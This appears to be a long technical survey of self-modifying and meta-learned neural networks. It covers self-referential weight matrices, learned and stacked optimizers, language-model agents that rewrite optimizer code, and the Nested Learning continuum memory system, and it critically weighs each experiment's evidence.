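Turning off self-modification lowered the SRWM's score on new levels by 4.7 points. The version without it has no fast weights, so this comparison measures the benefit of changing weights during play, whatever the method. DeltaNet, which changes its weights with a fixed slow matrix, scored 3.3 points higher than the same version. The SRWM's 1.4-point lead over DeltaNet is less than one standard deviation of either result.

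The gains over the version without self-modification came mainly from two games, Bigfish and Starpilot. Agents trained only on Bigfish scored about the same with or without self-modification. When trained on all six games, the self-modifying agent scored 9.0 on new Bigfish levels, while the agent without self-modification scored 4.7. DeltaNet scored 7.8, so here too fast weights account for most of the difference.

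The researchers had been unsure whether the weights would remain usable if changes accumulated over a whole game. The weights did remain usable, and the accumulation was necessary for the higher score on new levels. When the researchers restored the initial state every 50 steps, that score fell to 16.1, about the same as without self-modification.

The agent could set each of its four step sizes anywhere between 0 and 1, but all of them stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. This range doesn't fully describe how strongly the agent changed itself, because the size of an update also depends on the key and query. The flexibility also made the SRWM slower than DeltaNet. In these experiments, it processed 1,700 steps per second on one graphics processor, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet.

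### Parity and other string problems

The two designs differ much more in performance on some simple problems. In the parity task, a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is even. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, trained small networks on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 100. A string counted as correct only if every answer was right. The SRWM solved all the longer strings, and DeltaNet solved 11.8 percent. On two related tasks that involve recognizing repeated patterns, such as an even number of a's, the SRWM again scored 100 percent and DeltaNet scored zero.

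A third network in the same experiment, Recurrent DeltaNet, also scored 100 percent on all three tasks, so this result is weaker evidence for self-reference than it seems. Recurrent DeltaNet keeps its slow weights fixed and feeds each output back in as part of the next input. In an ordinary DeltaNet layer, the content of the memory does not affect the next key, value or step size. In Recurrent DeltaNet it affects them through the feedback, and in the SRWM it affects them because the matrix that stores the memory also computes them. This influence probably explains why both networks succeeded.

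Later work found that DeltaNet needs neither change. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that networks of DeltaNet's general type cannot solve parity with finite precision if their update matrices have only positive eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it doesn't turn. For a key of length one, one of DeltaNet's eigenvalues is 1 − b, where b is the step size, so it stays positive as long as b is below 1. If b can reach 2, the eigenvalue can reach −1, and the network can flip the sign of a stored number at each 1 in the string, so that the final sign gives the parity. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), a single DeltaNet layer can do this once its step size is doubled. Irie and Gershman now describe the doubled range as typical, so the setting that made DeltaNet fail in 2023 is no longer the usual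 one.

Irie and colleagues reported the best outcome from a search over many settings, so the 2023 results also show what a network can do at its best. Many of the SRWM and DeltaNet variants that were perfect on short strings made errors on longer ones. The researchers considered it rather obvious that feedback makes a network more powerful, but wrote that the power of self-reference needed further study.

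### How much self-reference adds

The SRWM modifies itself, but it also lacks the separate memory into which DeltaNet writes content from the input, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of self-reference. A hybrid that Irie and colleagues called SR-DeltaNet allows a better comparison. It keeps DeltaNet's fast memory and replaces only the slow matrix with an SRWM, so the main difference from DeltaNet is that the weights producing the keys, values and step sizes can now change.

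The researchers tested the self-referential SR-DeltaNet on a harder form of four ProcGen games, in which the agent sees only a small area around itself and has to remember the rest. After 800 million steps, it scored 59.0 on the training levels, compared with 51.8 for DeltaNet. On new levels they scored 38.5 and 38.0, a difference smaller than the standard deviations of three to four points. The researchers described the result as preliminary because the networks had only two layers.

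Most of the measured benefit in these experiments thus comes from fast weights, which DeltaNet also has. The strongest evidence for self-reference is the gain of almost three points on photographs when one network had to learn from two kinds of image. The results may understate the benefit of self-reference, since none of the tasks required a network to become better at learning over a long period. Irie and colleagues left tasks that measure self-improvement for future work.

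Researchers still use the design. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) uses a modified SRWM in a sampler, a network that learns to draw random examples from a complicated distribution, and reports that alternatives of similar size were generally less effective. This version combines the fast matrix with slow weights trained by gradient descent, so its results do not test full self-reference either.

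### Penalizing forgetting in outer training

A network that learns several tasks in a row usually gets worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to design an update rule that protects old knowledge. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) instead used outer training to find such a rule, and added a penalty for forgetting to the training objective.

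Suppose an SRWM reads labelled examples of task A, which turns its initial state into W_A, and then examples of task B, which turns W_A into W_AB. Outer training adjusts the initial state to reduce the sum of three terms:

−log p(A, using W_A) − log p(B, using W_AB) − log p(A, using W_AB)

Each p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of a new image from that task. The first two terms reward the network for learning each task when it appears. The third comes from testing it on task A again after task B. If the network has forgotten A and gives the correct label a probability of 0.2, this term is 1.6, while at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.1.

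Without the third term, accuracy on the first of two five-class tasks fell to about 20 percent, the level of guessing, once the network had learned the second. In one training run, the network first became able to learn tasks from one dataset and remembered them well, because it couldn't yet learn anything else. After about 2,800 training steps, it also began to learn tasks from the second dataset and to forget those from the first. Outer training had found an update rule that overwrote old knowledge, which the objective didn't penalize without the third term.

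The penalty also reduced forgetting on datasets that the researchers had not used in outer training. After learning five handwritten digits from MNIST and then five classes of photographs from CIFAR-10, a network trained with the penalty classified 81.5 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 43.7 percent for a network trained without it. Accuracy on the photographs was also slightly higher with the penalty, at 50.8 percent compared with 49.4 percent.

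On Split-MNIST, a standard test that divides the ten digits into five successive tasks of two digits each, the SRWM reached 84.5 percent accuracy after additional outer training with five tasks per sequence. The best competing method that stored no old examples reached 73.6 percent. In a harder test, where the network has to tell all ten digits apart at the end, the SRWM reached 84.3 percent and the best such competitor 79.0 percent. However, the researchers chose among versions of their network by testing them on MNIST images set aside for this purpose. When they used photographs to choose instead, accuracy on the easier test fell to 75.2 percent. They also didn't test a DeltaNet in these experiments, and their method should work with any network that processes sequences, so the results don't show that self-reference was necessary.

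The learned rule worked less well on sequences longer than those in outer training. On tasks made from Omniglot characters, accuracy was 92.3 percent with five tasks, 82.0 with ten and 67.6 with twenty. After outer training with five examples per class, giving the network fifteen lowered its accuracy on the harder version of Split-MNIST from 74.6 to 65.5 percent.

A network can also retain old tasks but learn new ones poorly. One SRWM, trained on sequences of two tasks, had to learn four in a row. At the end it still classified 64.3 percent of the first set of digits correctly, but only 31.2 percent of the clothing pictures in the last task, compared with 54.8 percent when it learned that task alone.

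Irie and colleagues also built a version in which the image-processing layers modify themselves, but it was too slow for experiments. Even in the smaller version, they found it very hard to work out what the learned update rule was doing. A model with two layers, 16 heads per layer and four blocks per head has 128 matrices to follow, all of which change with every example.

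## Optimizers that tune or train other optimizers

An optimizer is the program that changes a network's weights during training. In the SRWM experiments, people designed the optimizer that found the initial state and chose its settings. Other researchers have tried to learn the optimizer's design and settings too, by using one optimizer to tune or train another, but someone then has to choose the settings of the optimizer doing the tuning or training. Some researchers have responded by stacking further optimizers. Others had a group of optimizers train one another, or replaced the outermost optimizer with a rule that favours the best performers.

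### Tuning the step size by gradient descent

Training is slow if an optimizer's step size is too small, but if it is too large, each update overshoots and the error may grow. People usually find a good value by trial and error. In *Gradient Descent: The Ultimate Optimizer*, Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022) built on a method from 1999 to adjust the step size by gradient descent during training.

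Suppose the last update moved the weights by a step of size a against the gradient g_prev. A slightly larger a would have moved them slightly further in the same direction, and the gradient g at the new position shows how that would have affected the objective. The objective therefore changes with a at the rate −g · g_prev, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Gradient descent on a, with a step size c of its own, gives two updates:

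step size: a_new = a + c(g · g_prev)

weights: w_new = w − a_new g

If two successive gradients point the same way, the last step was too short, so the step size a grows. If they point in opposite directions, the last step overshot, so a shrinks.

In the earlier one-weight network, the weight starts at 2 and should reach 5. With a step size of 0.1, the first two gradients are −3 and −2.7, and their product is 8.1. With c = 0.01, the step size rises to 0.181, and the next update moves the weight to 2.79 instead of 2.57. If the step size started at 1.5, the first update would overshoot to 6.5, where the gradient is 1.5. The product would then be −4.5, and the step size would fall.

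The user now has to choose c instead of a, but the same reasoning applies to c. Write h for the product g · g_prev. Then

c_new = c + d(h × h_prev)

so c grows when two successive adjustments to the step size have the same sign. In the example, the next product is about 5.97. With d = 0.0001, c rises from 0.01 to about 0.015. Another optimizer could then tune d, and so on.

Deriving these formulas by hand is impractical for more complicated optimizers. Chandra and colleagues changed backpropagation slightly so that it computes gradients for the step sizes as well as the weights. In their program, each optimizer can take another optimizer as its tuner, so users can stack as many as they want. Each added optimizer increases the running time by only 1 to 2 percent.

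Every optimizer in the stack reduces the same objective, the model's error on the current batch of training data. People still choose that objective, the starting value of each step size, and the constant used by the outermost optimizer.

### What taller stacks achieved

In the first version of the paper, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, using stacks of optimizers whose step sizes all started at the same value. Each added optimizer widened the range of workable starting values by roughly a factor of ten, until the benefit levelled off at five or six. But the range grew only downwards, and every stack did badly when the step sizes started above 100. The researchers suggested that a step size that is too small still produces consistent gradients, which indicate that it should rise, while one that is far too large changes the weights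 so much at each step that the gradients carry little usable information.

The 2022 version added larger networks, including a language model that predicts text letter by letter. The researchers trained it with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step for each weight, and then added a tuner. The table gives the model's perplexity, which is lower when its predictions are better.

| Starting step size | Adam alone | Adam with a tuner |
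|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (too small) | 8.71 | 6.51 |
| 0.002 (an expert's choice) | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| 0.01 (too large) | 5.77 | 5.45 |

Only the improvement in the first row is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The tuner recovered much of the performance lost to the bad choice, but it didn't beat the expert.

On an image-recognition network, the tuner lowered the step size over time much as a hand-designed schedule did, and reached the same final result. The gain was largest when the researchers fine-tuned a much bigger image network from a step size of one millionth, where using a tuner cut the error from 91.5 percent to about 11 percent. A second tuner also let the network make significant progress from a starting value of 0.01.

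In these larger networks, if the tuners' own step sizes started too high, the weights diverged before the tuners could correct anything. The researchers therefore gave each optimizer a smaller starting step size than that of the optimizer it tuned, and used different values depending on whether the model's own step size started low or high. With these precautions, a single design for a stack of three gave reasonable results on all the tasks, for starting step sizes that spanned several orders of magnitude.

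In an interview for AIhub's *#NeurIPS2022 outstanding paper* (2022), the researchers said the settings at the top matter "less and less" as the stack grows. This holds for settings that are too small, but one that is far too large can still ruin the whole run.

In *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025) later gave what they describe as the first rigorous analysis of when tuning a step size this way converges. They also explained the instability that earlier researchers had reported, and they proposed remedies. Their experiments used convex problems, which are much easier than training a neural network because every local minimum is also a global one.

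### Learned optimizers that train each other

The stacks described so far adjust a few numbers in formulas that people wrote. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a neural network, which takes the gradient and other information about each weight as input and outputs the change to make to that weight. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) trained a learned optimizer on about 6,000 small machine-learning tasks. They trained it to minimize the average error, on held-out data, of the models it trained. They estimated the gradient of this error by making small random changes to the optimizer's weights and comparing the results, then used Adam to update those weights.

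Next, the researchers used the finished optimizer instead of Adam to train new learned optimizers from random weights. For the first 10,000 updates, the new optimizers improved about as fast as they did under Adam, but then they got worse. The finished optimizer had learned from runs of 10,000 steps, and the researchers suspected it needed training on longer ones.

The objective in outer training doesn't fully determine how a learned optimizer behaves. In one test, the task was to minimize ½(x − y)², which is zero wherever x equals y. Adam went to the nearest such point. The learned optimizer also moved towards x = y, but then continued to x = y = 0. It had acquired a bias towards small weights that wasn't part of this task. Metz and colleagues warned that they had no good methods for identifying such learned biases, and that some might not suit a user's goals.

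Adam had still trained the first learned optimizer. In 2021, Metz, Freeman and colleagues removed Adam altogether in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and randomly assigned members of this population to train the others. When an optimizer improved, it also became a better trainer, which sped up the improvement of the optimizers it was training.

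At first, none of the ten optimizers could train anything well, and they either diverged or learned slowly. The researchers guided the process with population-based training, which copies the better performers. About every three hours, they compared two optimizers on 100 tasks and kept the weights of the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. With 50 percent probability, a different member of the population then took over as trainer. Selection probably mattered most early on, because it could preserve a lucky improvement before any member could produce improvements reliably.

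After several days, the learned optimizers matched Adam when Adam used one step size for all tasks. They then improved faster and eventually beat Adam even when Adam used the best step size for each task. The run took ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores.

The tasks in this comparison came from the same collection that the optimizers trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on new kinds of problem. The researchers reported no run without selection and none with Adam as the trainer. The acceleration is consistent with a feedback loop, but the experiment doesn't show how much the loop contributed or whether it saved any computation. People chose the tasks, the measure of success, the design of the networks and the selection procedure, and the optimizers couldn't change any of them.

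A smaller experiment did compare different trainers. *Evolution strategies* are search methods that try many variations of a solution and move towards the best ones. *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2022) describes a neural network that learns how to make these moves. The researchers trained new copies of it in three ways: with CMA-ES, an established hand-designed method; with a learned strategy that was kept fixed; and with a strategy that started from random weights and was replaced by the best strategy it had trained whenever the score improved.

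The finished strategy raised the training score fastest, but the strategies it produced did poorly on simulated robots, which were not part of the training. Those produced by CMA-ES and by self-training did work on the robots. The researchers speculated that self-training helps because a strategy has to both do well on the tasks and keep improving itself.

Researchers still typically train learned optimizers with Adam or another outer optimizer, rather than having them train themselves, according to *Celo2* (2026). Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write that learned optimizers often can't compete with hand-designed ones because their training favours short runs. They shifted computation towards longer runs, where the optimizers fail, and added guidance from an expert. One resulting optimizer beat carefully tuned versions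 of AdamW and Muon, two leading hand-designed optimizers, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. Training this optimizer took less than seven hours on a single graphics processor.

### Selection in place of an outer optimizer

Metz and colleagues combined selection with gradients. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, used selection alone. Their network has three self-referential layers, closely based on the SRWM, but no outer training sets its initial state. It starts with random weights, and all later changes are ones it makes to itself. The method, called fitness monotonic execution, repeats three steps:

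1. Choose one of the stored versions of the network, with a higher probability for versions that have earned more reward per step.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it acts in its environment and keeps changing its own weights.
3. Store the changed version along with its average reward.

Better versions therefore get more computing time and leave more descendants. To limit storage, the researchers divided the range of performance into 100 bands and kept the 100 most recent versions in each. Unlike the success-story algorithm, which follows one history and undoes changes that fail its check, this method keeps many histories and runs the weaker ones less often. This also makes the method easier to spread over many processors.

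Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that a large enough network with fixed weights and a changing memory can imitate any self-referential network, if outer training can set the fixed weights. This fits the small differences between DeltaNet and the SRWM. Self-reference has a clear purpose when there is no outer training. Nothing else would give the fixed weights useful values, so the network has to be able to change all of them itself. The researchers acknowledge that some weights could stay at random values if the rest were flexible enough, but they didn't explore this exception.

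They compared the method with hill climbing, which worked the same way except that random noise of a well-chosen size replaced the self-changes. The first task was to choose between two slot-machine arms, one that always paid 1 and one that always paid 0. After about 40 rounds of self-change and selection, the network always chose the paying arm. Hill climbing did equally well.

The second task, Cartpole, was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and learned to keep the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber concluded that selection had favoured good ways of self-modifying as well as good behaviour. This is plausible, but they didn't directly test whether later versions made better changes to themselves than earlier ones.

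In the last task, the two arms swapped payoffs at random intervals. When the network received its previous reward as an input, it learned to switch arms after a swap. Without that input, it failed to adapt because a running network could not detect a swap, although selection could still favour versions with a higher average reward.

The reward, the selection rule, the 1,000-step runs and the form of the network all stayed fixed. Kirsch and Schmidhuber did not settle whether their selection rule should count as a minimal outer optimizer. Optimizers usually determine how a solution changes, but this rule only determines which solutions continue to change.

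*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) applies selection to networks that produce their own mutations. Each parent copies itself and adds random changes whose size and pattern depend on its own weights, so it can pass on a tendency to mutate more or less. It also produces a second network that performs the task, and the best-scoring third of the population become the next parents.

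They tested this on Cartpole, reversing the meaning of left and right after 600 generations and restoring it after 1,000. In all ten runs, the population returned to the perfect score of 500 steps after both switches, usually within a few generations of each. None of the five standard evolutionary methods did so consistently. Differences between individuals peaked soon after each switch, even though the method had no schedule for increasing exploration.

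On a harder task, controlling a four-legged robot, scores passed 2,000 within 1,000 generations, out of a maximum of around 4,000. The method also takes much more computation than drawing random mutations, and the networks grow quickly with the size of the task network. Pedersen and colleagues limited the weights to values between −20 and 20 to keep them numerically stable. They also added a little fixed noise to every copy, so that a network that had reduced its mutation rate to zero could still change. Earlier networks that copied themselves had sometimes lost the ability to do their task after several generations, because the copies were imperfect.

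### Language models that rewrite optimizers

In recent systems, language models edit the code of an optimizer. In *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026), one agent watched a training run and revised the optimizer up to 20 times. A second agent used records of earlier runs to rewrite the first agent's instructions, notes and library of code. The language models' weights, the second agent's instructions and the scoring rule stayed fixed, so the second agent could improve how the first one worked but not its own procedure for doing so.

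The researchers used three training tasks to select among the rewritten versions and three other machine-learning tasks to test whether the improvements carried over. Each score is the number of standard deviations above the result of that task's original optimizer.

| Version of the first agent | Training tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 10.48 | 8.71 |
| Best after generation 1 | 11.49 | 9.75 |
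| Best after generation 3 | 13.91 | 7.51 |
| Final, after generation 5 | 14.33 | 8.23 |

The score on the training tasks rose throughout, while the score on the other tasks peaked after the first generation and ended below its starting point. The first generation mainly added general advice, such as checking what each group of weights does before changing its optimizer. Later generations specialized in the three training tasks, recording more and more recipes for them. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout and measured success only on those three tasks.

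The final instructions still helped two other language models, whose scores on the same unfamiliar tasks rose from 1.18 to 6.54 and from −0.01 to 6.87. Lu and colleagues suggest that the stored advice makes up for a model's weaker choices but can interfere with a strategy that already works well. The stored code was risky to use without an agent to adapt it. On one image task, the unedited code reached 35 percent accuracy, while the original optimizer reached 56 percent.

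In *Escher-Loop* (2026), the optimizing agents also rewrite one another. Each agent is a program that builds prompts for a language model, so an agent that can improve code for a task can improve another agent's code in the same way. Measured scores guide these rewrites too.

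## Nested Learning and the continuum memory system

Most of the optimizers described above were programs separate from the networks they trained. In the 2025 paper that introduced HOPE, Behrouz and colleagues instead treat a model and its training as one set of optimization problems that run at different speeds, a view they call Nested Learning. They used it to design the continuum memory system, a group of weight blocks in which some change often and others rarely. HOPE combines this system with a memory that generates its own targets.

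### Levels and update frequencies

Each problem in a nested system has an objective, a stream of data and parameters that change. In ordinary language model training, the objective is the error in predicting the next word, the data is the training text, and the parameters are the model's weights. In DeltaNet's fast memory, the objective is the squared gap between v and Wk, the data is the keys and values from the current text, and the parameters are the entries of the matrix W.

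Behrouz and colleagues sort the problems into levels by update frequency, the number of updates per unit of time. One unit of time is a single update step on one data point. Problems that update more often are on faster levels. If two problems update equally often but one needs the other's new value to compute its own, the one computed first counts as faster. If neither needs the other's new value, they share a level.

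In most of the paper, the data in each problem are pairs of keys and values, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to return the right value for each key, so each problem is a memory. The keys and values can come from words or, in the case of optimizers, from gradients.

### Momentum as a memory of gradients

Momentum is a common addition to gradient descent. The optimizer keeps a running total m of its past steps and moves the weights by that total:

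m_new = m + (step size) × (gradient)

W_new = W − m_new

In the earlier one-weight example, the first update is unchanged, with m becoming −0.3 and the weight moving from 2 to 2.3. The second update takes m to −0.57 and the weight to 2.87, whereas plain gradient descent would have reached 2.57.

The update of m is itself a step of gradient descent on the objective −(m · g), where g is the latest gradient of the model's error. The gradient of this objective with respect to m is −g, so a descent step adds (step size) × g to m, as in the first formula. Training with momentum therefore contains two problems, one that stores gradients in m and one that reduces the model's error by changing W. Both m and W update once per data point, but m is on the faster level because the update of W uses the new m.

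Optimizers usually multiply the old m by a retention factor such as 0.9 before adding to it. If the gradients are of similar size, the current one and the six before it make up just over half of m, and those from more than 43 steps ago make up less than 1 percent. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this short memory contributes to catastrophic forgetting. When training moves on to a new task, m soon consists almost entirely of gradients from that task, so the optimizer has almost no record of which directions would damage performance on the old one.

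"Nested Learning" introduces M3, an optimizer that adds a second, slower momentum to hold older gradients. Image-recognition networks trained with M3 had lower error on both training and test images than those trained with AdamW or Muon. However, the experiment used a single dataset, so it didn't test whether M3 reduces forgetting. M3 also ran more slowly than Muon, and the researchers warn that it may be hard to use on larger networks.

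### Attention and feed-forward blocks as levels

The same reasoning applies to linear attention, which omits the softmax and adds vkᵀ to a matrix M for each input. If the objective is −(Mk · v), its gradient with respect to M is −vkᵀ, so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds vkᵀ to M. A larger M can always lower this objective further, which is why storing the same pair twice doubles the value the memory returns. The delta rule's squared error is smallest when Mk = v.

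The matrices that produce the keys, values and queries are on a slower level. In a training sequence of 1,000 words, the memory updates 1,000 times for each update of these matrices. An optimizer with momentum adds another level between the memory and the matrices.

For each query, ordinary softmax attention returns a weighted average of the stored values. This average is the point with the lowest weighted sum of squared distances to those values. If the stored values are 2 and 6, with weights of 3 and 1, the average is 3. Attention therefore solves a small optimization problem exactly, without taking gradient steps. Because it solves this problem again for every query, Behrouz and colleagues assign it an infinite update frequency.

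A transformer alternates attention with feed-forward blocks, small networks that process each position in the text separately and hold much of what the model learned in training. After release, these blocks have an update frequency of zero, while attention adapts immediately. The standard transformer has no parts that update at rates in between.

A small change turns a feed-forward block into a memory. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is a simple feed-forward layer if the matrix stays fixed while the model reads, and linear attention if the additive rule updates the matrix from a learned initial state. Behrouz and colleagues conclude that the variety of modern architectures is an "illusion", because the parts are all feed-forward networks that differ only in their objective, update rule and level.

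### How levels influence one another

Designing a nested system involves choosing the problems and their frequencies, and then choosing how the levels connect. Behrouz and colleagues describe several kinds of connection:

- **Conditioning.** The output of one level depends on the weights or output of another. In linear attention, slow weights produce the query and the fast memory answers it. In ordinary attention, the output depends directly on the stored keys and values.
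- **Backpropagation.** One error signal passes through blocks on different levels, and each block uses it to update at its own rate.
- **Initialization.** A slower level learns the initial state of a faster one.
- **Generating weights.** One network produces the weights of another, as in a hypernetwork.
- **Generating data.** One level produces what another learns from. In ordinary training, the network produces the gradients that its optimizer stores, so a change of architecture also changes the optimizer's data.

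The connections determine whether what the model learns from a text lasts. Most linear-attention models start each text with an empty memory and have no route from that memory back to the slow weights, so they lose everything the memory held when the text ends.

### The continuum memory system

The continuum memory system fills the gap between attention and frozen feed-forward blocks. In its basic form, it replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of k blocks, each of which processes the output of the one before:

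y = MLP_k(… MLP_2(MLP_1(x)) …)

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the technical name for such a block. Each block has its own chunk length C, and its weights θ change only at the end of a chunk:

at the end of a chunk: θ_new = θ − (sum of step size × gradient over the C inputs in the chunk)

at all other times: θ_new = θ

An engineer can replace the plain gradient with the output of another optimizer. The ordinary transformer is the special case with only one block, which never updates.

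Suppose a model has three such blocks and reads a text of 32,768 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Chunk length (tokens) | Updates over the text | First token read with changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 513 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 2,049 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 8,193 |

A name that appears at token 100 can affect the fastest block from token 513, but the slowest block only from token 8,193. Until then, the model needs attention or another fast memory to recall it. Every block accumulates gradients from every token, so the slowest block doesn't copy the name from the faster ones. The blocks differ in how many tokens they process before applying the accumulated gradient.

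Waiting to update a block's weights makes the computation faster, because the weights stay the same within a chunk and a computer can process all the chunk's tokens in parallel. The three blocks make only 84 updates over the whole text, although the computer still calculates a gradient for every token.

The drawback is that no gradient reflects what the block could have learned from earlier tokens in the same chunk. If the one-weight network is trained on its example twice, two separate updates take the weight from 2 to 2.57. A single update after both takes it to 2.6, because both gradients are −3. With a chunk of 30 such examples, the weight would jump to 11, further from the target of 5 than where it started, so long chunks need small step sizes.

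Behrouz and colleagues expect the range of speeds to reduce forgetting. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it and can contribute to the output. They add that backpropagation can return the lost knowledge to the fast block through its initial state, forming a loop. This loop works only while some slower level is still learning the initial states, so it stops if that learning ends when the model is released.

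A weakness of the example schedule is that all three blocks change together at tokens 8,192, 16,384, 24,576 and 32,768, because each chunk length divides evenly into the next. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), which builds on this memory system and adds a separate phase for consolidating memories, notes that forgetting can still happen when all the blocks update at the same time.

### What the blocks learn

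All the blocks reduce the task's own objective. For a language model, this is the error in predicting the next word, which outer training also reduces. Each target is therefore a word that anyone can read in the text, whereas DeltaNet's slow weights produce its targets.

The blocks also follow a fixed update rule. They don't compute their own targets, and the formula doesn't let them change their chunk lengths. On its own, the system is therefore closest to dynamic evaluation, except that different weights update at different rates. HOPE's self-modifying memory is the part that changes how the model learns.

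Even with a fixed objective, what the blocks learn depends on the text. A block updated on thousands of abusive messages becomes better at predicting abuse. If the updates continue while the model is generating text, its own output also becomes a source of training targets.

### Which changes last

Behrouz and colleagues describe three variants of the system. In the nested variant, each slower level learns the initial state of the next faster block, which returns to that state whenever its context ends. In the example, the block with chunks of 512 would reset every 2,048 tokens, after four updates, and the block with chunks of 2,048 would reset every 8,192 tokens. Only the slowest block would keep its changes through all these resets.

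In the sequential variant, the blocks form a chain and the slowest level learns all their initial states together. The independent variant learns the initial states in the same way, but each block processes the original input. The layer then combines the outputs, for instance with a learned weighted sum.

Behrouz and colleagues specify a reset only for the nested variant. In the other two, the update formula alone would carry every change from one document to the next until later updates overwrote it. An engineer could also restore the initial states after each document or each user, so whether a deployed model retains what it learned from one conversation would depend on a choice outside the update formula. In every variant, the keys and values that attention stores disappear with the text.

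### Adapting Llama-3

A continuum memory block is an ordinary feed-forward block that keeps updating, so engineers can convert an existing model. Behrouz and colleagues converted two versions of Meta's Llama-3 language model, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights. They used the trained feed-forward blocks as initial states, gave them different update frequencies, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The step size controls how far a converted model can move from the original, and when it is near zero the blocks hardly change.

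These models kept their ordinary attention, so the results are evidence about the continuum memory system and not about HOPE's self-modifying memory. The main comparison was with Llama-3 models that received the same additional training but had their feed-forward blocks frozen during use, so they could adapt only through in-context learning.

The first experiment used class-incremental learning, in which new categories arrive over time and the model must choose among all the categories it has seen so far. There were three datasets:

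- CLINC has 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, from ten areas such as travel and banking.
- Banking has 77 kinds of customer question, such as how to reset a card's PIN.
- DBpedia has short Wikipedia descriptions on 70 topics. The researchers used 10,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

The converted models had the highest accuracy on all three. They beat the Llama-3 models with frozen blocks and two other methods. One was elastic weight consolidation, which restricts changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, and the other was InCA, which adds an external learner to the language model. Behrouz and colleagues interpreted the advantage over these two methods as a sign that transferring knowledge between levels is critical. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the transfer, because the methods differ in many other ways. The comparison with frozen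 blocks is more informative, since both models had the same starting point and the same additional training.

### Two new languages

The next experiment tested forgetting more directly. The models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, into English using only material in their input. In one condition, the researchers taught and tested each language separately. In the other, the models learned one language after the other before translating from both. The score measured how closely a translation's characters matched those of a reference translation.

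The converted models matched or beat the model with frozen blocks when the languages were separate. When the languages came in sequence, the frozen model's scores fell sharply, almost to the level of its original training alone. The converted models' scores rose with each added level of memory, and with three added levels they nearly reached the frozen model's scores in the separate condition.

This is the best evidence for the design, because forgetting decreased as the researchers added levels. Some forgetting remained even with three levels, since the scores stayed slightly below a standard that the converted models had matched or beaten when they learned each language separately. The experiment also used only two languages, so it doesn't show how the models would do after ten languages or months of use.

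### The number and speed of levels

The researchers also varied the memory levels on tasks with long inputs. The models answered questions about fictional patient records of 5,000 to 7,000 words and about full research papers, and searched long texts for several hidden items. Every converted model beat both the frozen model and DuoAttention, a method that makes attention more efficient. Models with more levels generally did better.

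The effect of the slowest block's update frequency is less clear. Behrouz and colleagues write that performance fell when this block updated more often, because its memory was less persistent. But they also suggest that a setting of 2K may be preferable to 512, because it is much more efficient and performs nearly as well. That makes sense only if the numbers are chunk lengths. If so, updating more often, with chunks of 512, gave slightly better performance, which contradicts their first statement.

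The comparison also left out Cartridges, a method that trains a compact memory for a given text and sometimes beats ordinary in-context learning. Behrouz and colleagues say a fair comparison would need a separate study because their own models use more memory and the two methods require very different amounts of computation.

### Models trained from scratch

The researchers also compared a standard transformer with a model that had the same kind of attention but used the continuum memory system in place of feed-forward blocks. They trained both from scratch on about 50 billion tokens, then tested how well each retrieved information hidden in a long text. The table shows the scores for texts of 16,000 tokens.

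| Hidden information | Transformer | With continuum memory |
|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| A long random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| One item among similar ones | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| Several items, each with its own question | 29.8 | 30.6 |
| Several values for one key | 21.5 | 24.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the passkey task, which is the easiest. On the other tasks, the difference ranges from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.3. With texts of 4,000 tokens, the continuum memory model scored 35.2 at finding several values for one key, while the transformer scored 37.5. These results suggest that the blocks improve retrieval little when full attention is available, which is plausible because attention already keeps every past key and value.

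Removing the continuum memory system from the full HOPE model, which has no ordinary attention, raised perplexity from 12.24 to 13.04 and lowered average accuracy on common-sense questions from 58.1 to 57.3 percent. The system therefore helps with ordinary language modelling too, but its effect on accuracy is small.

*Introducing Nested Learning*, Google's announcement (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), presented the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In the full paper, Behrouz and colleagues write more cautiously that forgetting is not solved in general and that it follows naturally from compression. A network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to make room for new.

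### Training and use

Behrouz and colleagues also argue that a nested system has no clear boundary between training and use. They describe a language model's main training phase as a form of in-context learning, with the whole training dataset as the context. A model is either receiving information or isolated from it. Engineers end training by deciding to stop updating the slowest level and to cut it off from what the faster levels learn.

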